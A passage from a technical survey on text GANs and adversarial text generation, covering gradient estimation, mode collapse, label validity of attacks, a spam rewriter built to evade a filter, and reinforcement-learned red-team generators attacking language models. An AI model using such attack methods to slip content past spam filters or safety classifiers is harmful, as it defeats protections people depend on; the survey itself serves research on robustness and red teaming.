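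In a later comparison, Guo and colleagues' attack produced sentences that were more fluent than a rival method's but less similar to the originals, by automatic scores. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, ran the attack on short film reviews, against a BERT classifier that returned only its labels. It succeeded 57% of the time. Its outputs had a similarity score of 0.64, against 0.92 for Yuan and colleagues' own method, but it raised perplexity by only 186, against 344 for theirs. Yuan and colleagues were promoting their own attack, and the restricted access made the task harder than the setting in which Guo and colleagues obtained their best results.

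Researchers can avoid the gap if they don't need to generate sentences. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses the softmax relaxation only to calculate how sensitive models are near a given text. It leaves out the Gumbel noise because it doesn't draw adversarial sentences from the mixtures.

### Policy gradients

A policy gradient keeps real words throughout and does without the derivative of the choice. The generator samples a whole sentence, receives a score for it, called the reward, and makes that sentence more or less probable in future. The method rests on the identity

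$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights, $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability of producing sentence $x$ and $R(x)$ is its reward. The probability varies smoothly with the weights even though the sampled sentence doesn't. Nothing has to pass back through the discriminator or the victim, so an attacker can use this method on a system that reveals only its scores.

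The gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but single estimates can be far off. In the three-word example, if the rewards are 0.5 for "great", 0.9 for "fine" and 0.4 for "awful", the correct gradient for the score of "fine" is +0.09. A single sample never gives that value. It gives +0.59 if the generator draws "fine", −0.17 if it draws "great" and −0.14 if it draws "awful". About two times in three, the estimate lowers the score of "fine" even though that word has the highest reward.

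Subtracting the average reward, here about 0.63, keeps the gradient correct on average and makes the estimates vary less. The three values become +0.18, +0.04 and +0.08. But a text generator chooses among thousands of words at every position, and Jang and colleagues note that the variance grows with the number of dimensions in the sample. In their comparison, networks filled in the lower half of handwritten digits using 20 choices, each among ten options. The policy gradient had a final loss of 73.1, against 59.0 for Gumbel-softmax and 59.7 for the straight-through version. This task is small compared with writing a sentence, so the figures indicate only the direction of the difference for text.

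SeqGAN brought policy gradients to text GANs. Its generator is a recurrent network that treats each next word as an action, and the reward is the discriminator's estimated probability that the finished sentence is real. But a single score doesn't show which words were wrong. If "the movie great it is is" scores 0.1, every word gets the same low reward, including the good opening, "the movie".

Yu and colleagues spread the score over the words with rollouts. After each word $y_t$, the generator completes the sentence $N$ times at random, and the average score of these completions becomes the value of that word:

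$$Q(y_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(Y^{(n)}\big),$$

where each $Y^{(n)}$ is a full sentence that begins with the words chosen so far. With 16 completions per word, a sentence of 20 words needs 304 extra sentences, since the last word needs none. Yu and colleagues also train the generator as an ordinary language model before the game begins.

Without this head start, the generator may get no useful reward early in training. In *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) point out that an untrained generator's sentences are so obviously fake that a reward for whole sentences gives it nothing to learn from. If every sample scores close to zero, the rewards don't show which samples are better. Their system, ScratchGAN, uses a discriminator that scores the text after every word, and it averages over large batches to steady the gradient. With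 these changes they trained a text GAN without the head start, though many other techniques they tried brought no significant gain. Training this way is therefore difficult but possible, though the quality and variety of the resulting sentences are a separate question.

### A spam attack trained by policy gradient

Wong (2017), in *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, used a policy gradient to train a generator that rewrites spam so that a filter lets it through. The victim was a Naive Bayes classifier, which adds up evidence from individual words and ignores their order, and it reached 96.0% accuracy on emails from the energy company Enron and on spam. It takes the place of the discriminator, and its weights never change. The reward for rewriting $x$ as $x'$ was

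$$R = \lambda_{\text{adv}}\, Q_-(x') + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\, \cos\big(J(x), J(x')\big).$$

Here $Q_-$ is the probability that the victim assigns to the wrong label, "not spam", and $J$ is the code that a separate autoencoder produces for a message. Their weights, $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$, add up to one. No network in this system learns to tell human writing from generated writing, so nothing rewards fluency directly. Wong describes the method as inspired by GANs and suggests adding a true discriminator later.

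Wong first trained on 1,717 spam messages. The generator learned to delete or replace words typical of spam, such as "prize" and "medication", but the examples Wong prints as rewrites of correctly caught spam stayed below the 0.5 probability of "not spam" needed to change the label. One message offering a "more fresh version of program" came back as "we have have your version of programs", and its probability rose from 0.00008 to 0.002. Another, about looking younger and losing weight, became "my age l i ve a long times weight weeks in in best", and its probability rose from about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ to $4 \times 10^{-10}$.

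That second increase is large only as a ratio. If the reward uses the probability itself, as the formula states, the increase adds less than a billionth to the reward, too little to guide training. The similarity term must have dominated the reward for such messages, and some of the apparent progress may come from generator mistakes that happened to remove spam words.

Wong then trained on the 171 spam messages for which the victim model's confidence was lowest. One of the resulting examples did cross the threshold, its score rising from 0.008 to 0.984. The original message introduced its sender as the son of a late president, and the rewrite ended "am kind of of president - president president ceo".

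Later in training, the generator got a higher reward more easily by stringing together words common in Enron's ordinary emails, as in "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda ebiz bro anderson anderson tiger". The victim classifier doesn't use word order, so it gave these lists a very high probability of not being spam, and the increase in reward outweighed the penalty for dissimilarity. In every experiment, the output then deteriorated into repeated, nearly meaningless tokens within one to four passes through the data.

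Because of this collapse, Wong reports selected examples and no success rate, so the paper can't show how often the attack works. The paper does show how a generator can get a high reward for text that no longer resembles a message.

### Moving the game to codes

The remaining route keeps words out of the game altogether. With a sentence code $c = G_\theta(z)$ and a critic $C$, the gradient is an ordinary product of derivatives:

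$$\nabla_\theta\, C(G_\theta(z)) = \nabla_c\, C(c) \cdot \nabla_\theta\, G_\theta(z).$$

Zhao and colleagues take this route. The decoder then selects the words, so it can reintroduce errors. A loss from the victim model would also have to pass back through the decoder's word choices, where the derivative is zero.

In Haidar and Rezagholizadeh's comparison, the adversarial autoencoder that this attack builds on did worse than the GANs that work on softmax outputs. On the inference corpus, its BLEU-4 score was 0.17, compared with 0.30 for the ordinary softmax GAN. On news text, the autoencoder scored 0.00. They ran it on single characters, but the attack uses whole words, so these results may not carry over to the attack. They also found the autoencoder harder to train than the text-based systems.

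Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of decoding errors directly, in an attack without a GAN. They make small changes to a sentence's embeddings, following the gradient of a local copy of a classifier, and then decode the result with the part of BERT that predicts missing words. A single small change usually decodes to the same word, so the attack keeps changing the altered embedding until it decodes to a different one.

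The loss includes a term that rewards the decoder for accurately recovering an unaltered sentence, because the quality of the output was expected to depend on that accuracy. Removing the term raised the attack's success rate against BERT from 97% to 100%, but the similarity score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 and the increase in perplexity went from 344 to 876. Even with the term, human judges gave the original label to only 68% of the rewritten film reviews, compared with 92% of the unaltered ones.

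## Why do text GANs write disfluent and repetitive sentences?

Text GANs tend to fail in two ways. Some of their sentences are disfluent, like the earlier sample "The Two boys in glasses are all girl". They also suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator keeps producing a few kinds of sentence and leaves out the rest. Each sentence may then be fluent on its own, so the repetition is noticeable only when someone compares many of them. The two failures have different causes, and fixing one can make the other worse.

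### Broken sentences

Noisy training signals cause some of the disfluency, since a single score for a whole sentence doesn't show which word was wrong. Scoring every word helps, but those scores can mislead too. *MaskGAN* (Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai, 2018) trained a generator to fill in blanks in real text, with a discriminator that scored each word. In the paper's example, "the director director guided the series", one "director" is wrong, but the original could have been "the associate director guided the series" or "the director expertly guided the series". A discriminator that received only the finished sentence gave both words the same probability of being real, so its scores didn't properly penalise the repetition. Fedus and colleagues solved this by also giving the discriminator the text with its blanks, which shows which words are real. This solution doesn't work when the generator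 writes the whole sentence, because there are no real words to show the discriminator.

Errors also build up along the sentence. If each word had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, 67% of 20-word sentences would contain no errors, but only 45% of 40-word sentences. In practice, one error makes the next more likely. An ordinary language model learns to predict each word from the real words before it, so it isn't trained to continue a sentence that already contains errors. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and many proposed GANs as a cure because a GAN's generator trains on sentences it generates.

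The generators were also small, so some of the disfluency in GAN output is not caused by adversarial training. MaskGAN's generator had two recurrent layers of 650 units each. Networks of this kind write muddled sentences even with a dependable training signal. In *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018), an ordinary language model trained on news without a discriminator wrote "Researchers are expected to comment on where a scheme is sold", which is grammatical but makes little sense.

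### Missing kinds of sentence

Mode collapse comes from what the training objective penalises. Suppose the real data contains four kinds of film review in equal shares: praise for the acting, praise for the plot, complaints about the acting and complaints about the plot. Let $p_i$ be the share of kind $i$ in the real data and $q_i$ its share in the generator's output.

Ordinary language models train by maximum likelihood, which means raising the probability that the model assigns to real text. In this example the loss is

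$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i.$$

In a GAN, the ideal discriminator gives kind $i$ the score $D_i = p_i/(p_i + q_i)$. With the variant of the game that trains the generator to maximise $\log D$, the generator's loss is

$$-\sum_i q_i \log D_i.$$

| Generator's output | Maximum-likelihood loss | GAN generator's loss |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds, a quarter each | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Three kinds, a third each | Infinite | 0.85 |
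| One kind only | Infinite | 1.61 |
| All four kinds equally, but a quarter of the output is nonsense | 1.67 | Infinite |

The maximum-likelihood loss averages over real sentences, so it becomes infinite if the generator gives one kind of real sentence zero probability. The GAN loss averages over generated sentences, so the missing kind doesn't appear in it. The loss rises only indirectly, because the generator now writes the other three kinds too often and their scores fall from 0.5 to 0.43. Generating nonsense takes some probability away from real sentences, which maximum likelihood penalises mildly, but a perfect discriminator gives nonsense a score of zero, which makes the GAN loss infinite. Real discriminators are never perfectly certain, so in practice the loss is large rather than infinite.

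The original version of the game, by contrast, penalizes the two faults equally. Dropping one kind of sentence and making a quarter of the output nonsense each raise its value 0.19 above the minimum. The penalties are also equal when the reward is $D$ itself, as in SeqGAN, where either fault lowers the average reward from 0.5 to 0.43.

The training signal is still lopsided because the generator learns only from sentences it writes. Suppose the generator writes the missing kind with probability 0.001 and has one adjustable score for each kind. With $D$ as the reward, the policy gradient on the missing kind's score is about 0.0006. For the generator that writes a quarter nonsense, the gradient on nonsense's score is about −0.11, almost 200 times as strong. Maximum likelihood would raise the missing kind's score with a gradient of 0.249. A GAN can therefore stop writing nonsense fairly quickly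 but may take a very long time to recover a kind of sentence it has lost.

These figures also assume that the discriminator fully adapts after every change to the generator, but actual training alternates small updates to the two networks. If the current discriminator scores the four kinds at 0.50, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.51, the generator scores highest by writing only the second kind. The discriminator then learns to reject that kind, and the generator moves to another. This cycle can continue without the generator ever covering all four.

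### How repetition buys quality

A score that measures only the quality of single sentences can't detect mode collapse. Yu and colleagues scored SeqGAN with a corpus version of BLEU, which only checks short word sequences against real text. As Caccia and colleagues point out, a model that repeats one good sentence gets a perfect score.

Lowering the sampling temperature makes this trade in any language model, without further training. The sampling temperature works like the softmax temperature in the previous section, but it applies during generation instead of during training. At a temperature of 2, the news model of Caccia and colleagues produced strings such as "Front wants zero house blood number places than above spin". At 0.7 it produced plausible news sentences about different subjects. At zero it always generated the same sentence, about a company's shares rising 1.5 percent.

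Raising the temperature during training doesn't reliably restore diversity, because the generator can adapt to it. Caccia and colleagues trained 30 GANs that differed only in training temperature and found that higher temperatures reduced diversity.

SeqGAN's other test had the same weakness. It used artificial data from an oracle, a small recurrent network with random weights that can compute the exact probability of any generated sequence. Researchers ranked GANs by the average negative log-probability the oracle assigned to their output, where lower is better. Four published GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74, and an ordinary language model scored 9.40. Caccia and colleagues then lowered the language model's temperature, and its score fell to 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4 and to 4.58 at 0.001. Both scores were better than any of the GANs' scores, but the model with the best score was useless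 because at 0.001 it repeats a single sequence.

### The temperature sweep

Measuring quality and diversity separately can still leave it unclear which model is better, because one may score higher on quality and the other on diversity. Caccia and colleagues generated text from each model at a range of temperatures, which traces a curve of quality against diversity. A model whose curve is better everywhere is the better choice for any mix of the two.

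The researchers tuned their own GAN more extensively than the ordinary language model they compared it with. They built the GAN by extending SeqGAN with improvements from several later papers, including scores for each step and a learned baseline to stabilize the gradient. For each dataset, they tried over 300 configurations of the GAN and a sixth as many of the language model, which used the same code with adversarial training switched off. They also tested published GANs and found that most of the official code was prone to extreme mode collapse.

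On the artificial data, the language model beat SeqGAN, LeakGAN and the researchers' own GAN across the whole range of quality and diversity. Cooperative training, a more complicated method whose objective resembles maximum likelihood, only matched the language model.

The experiments on real text used news articles and short image captions. BLEU-5, the version of BLEU for five-word sequences, measures quality. Self-BLEU-5 applies the same calculation between the model's own sentences, so a high score means they repeat each other.

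| Text | News: BLEU-5 | News: Self-BLEU-5 | Captions: BLEU-5 | Captions: Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real training text | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary language model | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

On captions, LeakGAN and the language model have the same quality score, but LeakGAN's sentences are more repetitive. On news, the language model at a temperature of 0.8 does better than LeakGAN on both quality and repetition. SeqGAN's news sentences are less repetitive than the language model's but far lower in quality, so one row of scores per model isn't enough to rank the two. Caccia and colleagues ranked them by sweeping the temperature, and the language model did better than every GAN they tested on news.

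BLEU is a weak measure of quality, since it scores the language model's news higher than real news. When Caccia and colleagues chose a temperature at which the language model's BLEU score matched that of real text, the samples were often incoherent. They therefore added two broader tests. The first measures the perplexity of the generated text, which indicates its quality. The second trains a language model on the generated text and measures how well it predicts real text, which it does badly if the generated text is poor or leaves out things found in real text. The ordinary language model also beat the GANs on these tests. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues warn that such tests may favour language models, because the models used for evaluation are trained with the same objective.

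Caccia and colleagues also tracked the diversity of their generators' output during training, using entropy, which measures how widely a generator spreads its probability. Entropy dropped sharply when adversarial training replaced the initial maximum-likelihood training. The best GANs moved least from their pretrained starting point, with long pretraining and the smallest learning rates. The researchers conclude that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulties of adversarial training on discrete words. A GAN's apparent gain in quality may therefore be just a fall in entropy, which lowering the temperature produces without adversarial training.

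### MaskGAN and ScratchGAN

Some of the best evidence that a discriminator can improve sentences comes from MaskGAN. Fedus and colleagues compared it with MaskMLE, the same fill-in-the-blank network trained by maximum likelihood. On film reviews, a separate language model's perplexity was 108.3 on MaskGAN's samples and 273.1 on MaskMLE's. Human raters preferred MaskGAN's reviews in 44% of comparisons and MaskMLE's in 18%, with no preference in the rest. They also preferred MaskGAN's reviews to an ordinary language model's by 58% to 16%, but preferred real reviews to MaskGAN's by 62% to 17%. On shorter news snippets, MaskGAN's lead over the language model was smaller, at 35% to 27%.

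These judgements compare one pair of texts at a time, so they can't reveal repetition across the whole set. Fedus and colleagues measured that repetition by counting how many of the word sequences in a large sample were distinct.

| Distinct sequences of | MaskGAN | MaskMLE | Ordinary language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two words | 38.2% | 43.6% | 40.6% |
| Three words | 70.7% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| Four words | 88.2% | 92.6% | 91.9% |

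The paper is inconsistent about which samples these figures come from. The text describes 10,000 generated film reviews of 40 words each, but the table caption describes 1,000 news snippets of 20 words each. The larger sample seems more likely, because only about 40% of the two-word sequences are distinct, and a sample of 20,000 words would normally contain less repetition. Either way, the loss of diversity is mild, and no two complete samples from any model were the same.

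MaskGAN's samples kept their quality during adversarial training, but its perplexity on real validation text fell slightly and then climbed to 400 in the final model. Fedus and colleagues suspect that it drops possibilities mainly near the ends of sequences, because by then it has rarely produced the right preceding words. They don't report how MaskMLE performs at a lower sampling temperature, so MaskGAN's advantage could come partly from better recovery after errors and partly from lower diversity.

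ScratchGAN, by de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, came closest to answering the criticism of Caccia and colleagues. It trains without maximum-likelihood pretraining by using the large batches and word-by-word scores described in the previous section. The large batches helped most. Regularisation, such as switching off random units and penalising large weights, keeps the discriminator from memorising the training text, so its scores vary more smoothly.

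"Training Language GANs from Scratch" compared generated and real text using a Fréchet distance, which measures the distance between two sets of sentence embeddings and is sensitive to both quality and diversity. On news, ScratchGAN's distance was 0.015, compared with 0.084 for a SeqGAN-like system without pretraining. ScratchGAN also did slightly better than an ordinary language model of the same period on both news and Wikipedia text. None of 50 runs with different random starting points collapsed.

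ScratchGAN still did worse than the language model on other measures. Its perplexity on real news was 154, against 42 for the language model, so it gave much less probability to what people had written. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues attribute this partly to the objectives, since maximum likelihood spreads probability over all the data while training against a discriminator rewards quality more than diversity. But they also say that ScratchGAN's grammar and local consistency need to improve. Their comparison supports parity on some measures but doesn't show that either kind of training is better overall.

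### Discriminators for pretrained language models

These results come from small networks that had to learn English from a few hundred thousand to a few million sentences. In current work, the generator is usually a pretrained language model that already writes fluently. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that researchers have returned to adversarial ideas for robustness and alignment rather than for generating text from scratch. Its method uses a single language model as both generator and discriminator.

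A discriminator has a clear task in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a discriminator to tell the student's answers from the teacher's and uses its score as the student's reward. This consistently beat the usual method of training the student to reproduce the teacher's text. A student with 14 billion parameters became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on an automatic evaluation. The evaluation averages quality scores, so it can't show whether the student's answers also became less varied.

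The discriminator's reward still changes as the student changes. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the reward depends on which student answers the discriminator trains against, and adds persistent comparisons to stabilise it. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues had tried training against past versions of their networks and found no benefit, but they were training a small generator from scratch. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) takes an approach similar to distillation but compares the model's answers with reference answers. Its discriminator is a language model that reads a task and one answer and judges whether the answer is a reference or was generated.

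Some specialised text GANs still use maximum-likelihood pretraining, as older ones did. *ToxiGAN* (2026), which generates examples of toxic language to train classifiers, has a separate generator for each class and pretrains each one this way on real examples.

In these systems, the discriminator gives the model a reward that adapts to its current faults. Pretraining provides most of the fluency but does not remove the pressure towards repetition.

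### Collapse in an attack

A victim loss adds to this pressure. Suppose the four kinds of review fool the victim classifier 20%, 30%, 30% and 60% of the time. A generator that covers all four equally has a flip rate of 35%. If it writes only the last kind, the flip rate rises to 60%, but the GAN loss also rises, from 0.69 to 1.61. If the attack subtracts the flip rate times some weight from the GAN loss, writing only the last kind gives a lower total loss than covering all four equally once the weight exceeds about 3.7. Any weight above zero shifts some of the output towards the last kind, because a small move away from equal shares hardly changes the GAN loss.

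The flip rate can rise as the generator's output becomes less varied. If one phrase flips the victim model's prediction on 900 of 1,000 reviews, the flip rate is 90%, though the attack may have found only one weakness. A generator that fills in a single template can reach the same rate. Using the 900 successes as extra training data would mostly teach the victim model about that phrase.

A generator can also collapse by learning to change predictions in only one direction, such as from negative to positive. It may flip 95% of negative reviews but only 5% of positive ones, for a success rate of 95% on a test set of negative reviews and 50% on a balanced one. Readers can't detect the collapse from either figure unless the researchers report the two directions separately. Xu and colleagues found a one-directional attack like this. Wong's spam generator ended up listing words from ordinary company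 emails. Its output was repetitive and no longer read as messages.

### Narrowing without a discriminator

This narrowing also happens without a GAN. Recent work on red teaming, which means testing a model with inputs meant to make it misbehave, uses reinforcement learning to train a pretrained language model to write such inputs, with a reward for each success against a target model. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the generator and the target together and found that the generator's inputs tended to lose diversity. Two recent techniques for preventing this didn't solve the problem.

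In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured how the diversity of a generator's attempts changed over three runs of 24 updates each. The generator wrote eight attempts per task, and Tava measured diversity as the average distance between their embeddings. By the end, the runs kept 61% to 63% of their starting diversity. The share of tasks on which the first attempt succeeded rose from between 0% and 4% to between 58% and 85%, and the share of attempts that were near-duplicates rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%. The attempts also became longer, which by itself brings embeddings closer together. When attempts of similar length were compared, the retained diversity was 68% to 72%, so length explains some of the loss. Tava also looked at the results before deciding when to stop, which makes the reported uncertainty too small.

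In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava investigated why the generator's attempts became less varied. In the 24-update main run, the most common four-word opening began 7% to 16% of attempts in updates 7 to 11 and 83% to 88% in the last four updates. The attempts became less varied even when the target never changed, so the generator wasn't just reacting to a target that had learned to resist most approaches. Halving the learning rate delayed the loss of variety and left more diversity after 24 updates, but didn't prevent the loss.

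From the start of training, successful attempts were closer to one another than attempts in general were. Late in the main run, attempts with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. This advantage is enough for one kind of attempt to take over. If each kind's share grew in proportion to its success rate, a kind with this advantage would go from 10% of attempts to 85% in about 22 updates. Tava didn't directly test whether the reward causes the takeover, and each condition had only one run.

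Measures based on exact wording can fail to detect repetition. In Tava's experiment, a measure of overlapping three-word sequences stayed within 4% of its starting value even as the embeddings converged and one opening became dominant. Attempts for the same task had shared few such sequences from the start, so the measure was already near its limit. MaskGAN's counts of distinct sequences also depend on exact wording, so a generator could keep making the same point in different words without lowering them.

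Rewarding the generator for diversity, an obvious remedy, has had mixed results so far. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity term slightly lowered success on familiar tasks but increased success on unfamiliar ones and made the successful tests more varied. With some other settings, including the ones that had worked best without the term, training broke down and the generator hardly ever succeeded. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that, in the methods it studied, a generator can satisfy the diversity term by rewording a few strategies. *PIPETTE* instead rewards the generator for covering strategies that aren't yet in its record of earlier attempts.

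## Why does training a generator to fool a classifier change the true label?

A victim loss rewards the generator when the victim, the classifier under attack, assigns a label other than the intended one. A generator meant to write positive reviews is therefore rewarded when the victim labels them negative. An accurate victim mostly gives that label to reviews that really are negative, so the most dependable way to get the reward is to write a negative review. "The movie is awful" lowers the victim loss at least as well as a positive review that the victim misclassifies.

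Wong recognised that a reward from the victim classifier was not enough by itself, and the spam attack included a similarity term so that a person would still call the rewritten message spam.

### How an accurate victim makes flips invalid

Suppose a generator rewrites 1,000 positive reviews, and 100 of the rewrites are truly negative. The victim classifier mislabels 5% of the reviews in each class.

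| True label of the rewrite | Victim's label: negative | Victim's label: positive |
|---|---|---|
| Still positive (900) | 45 | 855 |
| Now negative (100) | 95 | 5 |

The attack records 140 flips, but in 95 of them the rewrite is truly negative and the victim's new prediction is correct, so 68% of the flips are invalid. This share rises when the victim is more accurate. At a 1% error rate, the victim flips on 99 truly negative rewrites and only 9 others, so 92% of the flips are invalid.

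If $r$ is the share of rewrites whose true label has changed and $e$ is the victim's error rate, the invalid share of the flips is

$$\frac{r(1-e)}{r(1-e) + (1-r)e}.$$

Half of the flips are invalid when the rate of label changes $r$ equals the victim's error rate $e$. For a victim with 1% error, 10 label changes in 1,000 rewrites are enough.

The calculation assumes two classes, a clear true label for every rewrite, and the same error rate on rewrites as on ordinary reviews. The last assumption is the weakest, because an attack is designed to cause errors. If the victim misclassifies 40% of the rewrites that keep their label, the 900 positive rewrites give 360 genuine errors, and the invalid share falls to 21%. But the same search can change more labels. If 500 of the rewrites are truly negative, the flips consist of 475 correct answers and 200 errors, and the invalid share goes back up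 to 70%.

Some rewrites may have no clear label, but the victim classifier still assigns them one. Suppose that out of 1,000 rewrites of positive sentences, 100 are truly negative, 200 are unreadable and 700 are still positive. If the victim labels half of the unreadable ones negative and classifies 95% of the others correctly, it produces 230 flips. Only the 35 flips that are still positive, or 15%, are valid.

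The formula also predicts that improving the victim raises the invalid share, other things being equal. That fits the pilot study by Zhao and colleagues, in which people judged fewer rewrites to be similar to the original when the victim was stronger. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted invalid images after attacking an unusually robust image classifier. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and it fooled the classifier on 2,629 of 10,000 small photographs. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled those 2,629 images. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four raters, or one confident person, gave the original label.

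By that test, 727 of the images, or 28%, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the classifier, because the image now clearly showed something else. This attack uses no generator, so optimizing an image to fool a classifier can change its true label even without one. Bartoldson and colleagues didn't repeat the count with a weaker classifier, but they cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks.

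### How training spreads the label changes

Training makes rewrites that flip the victim classifier's prediction more common. If the classifier has a 5% error rate, its prediction flips on 95% of rewrites that change the label and 5% of those that keep it. If the share of each kind grew in proportion to its flip rate, label-changing rewrites would go from 10% of the output to 68% after one round and 98% after two. Actual training is slower, and other loss terms counteract this shift, but the victim loss still moves the generator toward changing the label.

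The usual victim loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the victim gives to the wrong label. This loss keeps falling as $p$ rises, even after the victim's label has flipped. A borderline error with $p = 0.6$ has a loss of 0.51, while a plainly negative review with $p = 0.99$ has a loss of 0.01. A generator that has already fooled the victim can therefore lower its loss further by making the review truly negative. The cut-off in Guo and colleagues' victim loss reduces this problem.

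Training gives the generator less incentive to change the true label if it can fool the classifier just as reliably without doing so. *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (2019) reports what looks like such a case. Its generator, trained by reinforcement learning, learned to insert misspellings and paraphrases at the words most important to the classifier. When people labelled 100 successful examples, 94.6% of their labels matched the original. The raters saw the original text next to each rewrite, which may have biased them towards its label, but misspelling a word clearly changes the meaning less than replacing it with its opposite.

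People who try to fool a classifier can also change the true label. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that people's word changes preserved a review's sentiment less well than algorithms' changes did. Word-substitution algorithms can also change the label. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacked texts, includes a review in which one such algorithm replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic".

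### One discriminator for each class

Ren and colleagues trained the same generator with and without discriminators, which provides the clearest evidence of how a victim loss affects labels.

Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. The encoder turns a review into a mean and a spread for each number in the latent code, and the system samples a code from those distributions. The decoder writes a review from the code and a vector for the chosen class. The autoencoder's own loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction and keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution.

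The full objective has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{VAE}} + \phi\, L_{\text{adv}} + \sum_k L^k_{\text{disc}}.$$

$L_{\text{VAE}}$ is the autoencoder's loss. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the victim loss, $-\log p$ as above, and $\phi$ sets its weight. Each $L^k_{\text{disc}}$ is the GAN objective with the discriminator for class $k$. The victim is a convolutional network with fixed weights. Ren and colleagues first train the generator as an ordinary autoencoder. Gumbel-softmax mixtures let gradients pass from the victim and the discriminators back to the generator.

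With $\phi = 0$, the victim's label differed from the chosen class for 10.3% of the texts modelled on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 20.1% of those modelled on IMDB reviews. Raising $\phi$ increased the flip rate, but it also made the text less fluent. The comparison with and without discriminators gave these results:

| Data | Discriminators | Flip rate | Printed perplexity | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
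| Rotten Tomatoes | Yes | 90.2% | 2.79 | 75% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | No | 94.1% | 7.32 | 15% |
| IMDB | Yes | 93.9% | 2.88 | 73% |
| IMDB | No | 94.3% | 7.41 | 12% |

Removing the discriminators raised the flip rate slightly but eliminated most of the validity. Ren and colleagues explain that the easiest way to write a positive review that the victim classifier labels negative is to add a few negative words such as "bad". A discriminator trained on real positive reviews can penalise "the acting is bad", because few positive reviews contain it.

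The victim loss therefore drives the label change, and the class discriminators limit it. Without the discriminators, the flip rate on IMDB moved by only 0.4 points, while validity fell by 61. This comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from reversed labels, because the text also became much less fluent and some of the reviews may have been impossible to classify.

The reported perplexities may be average negative log-probabilities per word, because the printed formula leaves out the exponential that would turn this average into a perplexity. A perplexity of 2.79 would be implausibly low for film reviews, since it is equivalent to a uniform choice between fewer than three words at each step. If the figures are averages of natural logarithms, the Rotten Tomatoes perplexities are about 16 with the discriminators and 1,500 without them.

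The validity figures come from 100 hand-judged texts per setting, and Ren and colleagues don't describe the judges. If the true rate is 75%, the sampling error on 100 texts is about 8 points either way, far too little to explain a 60-point gap.

Multiplying the flip rate by the validity estimates the share of texts that both fool the victim and keep the chosen class. This gives 68% with the discriminators and 14% without them on Rotten Tomatoes, and 69% and 11% on IMDB. Multiplying is right if the judges read only texts that had fooled the victim, or if validity and flipping are independent. Independence is doubtful, because an accurate victim flips more often on texts whose label has changed. Ren and colleagues also define a valid text as one that people put in the chosen class and the victim gets wrong, so the validity figure may already include the flips. Whichever reading is correct,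 the share is much higher with the discriminators. On Rotten Tomatoes, it must lie between 65% and 75% with them and between 9% and 15% without them.

Ren and colleagues then trained the victim classifier on generated reviews, labelled with the class the generator was supposed to write. Its accuracy rose from zero to over 90% on held-out generated reviews and did not fall on ordinary reviews. But if people would reject about a quarter of those labels, a classifier that agreed with people would probably score below 90%. Some of the improvement probably comes from the classifier learning the generator's wrong labels.

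A class-specific check can also work without a GAN. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* replaces phrases in a review with the suggestions of a pretrained language model. A second language model, fine-tuned to take the class into account, filters the suggestions. A replacement phrase $b$ passes if

$$\frac{L(b \mid \text{original class})}{\max_{\text{other classes}} L(b \mid \text{other class})} \geq 1,$$

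where $L$ is the phrase's likelihood in its surrounding text. In a complaint that the food "has really plummeted", the word "soared" should fail this test, because it fits a positive review better than a negative one.

Human judges found that 77.1% of this attack's successful rewrites kept the original sentiment, compared with 49.8% and 53.5% for two rival attacks that filter or rank by similarity in meaning. The attacks also generate phrases differently, so the filter may not account for the whole difference. Fewer than 40% of the rewrites kept the full original meaning, which is consistent with a filter that checks only the class.

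### A generator with no discriminator

In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) trained a generator against a victim classifier with no discriminator for realism, which isolates the victim loss. Only the other terms of the objective, which compare the rewrite with the original, can keep the output readable.

The generator is an autoencoder that rewrites Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens. Its loss is

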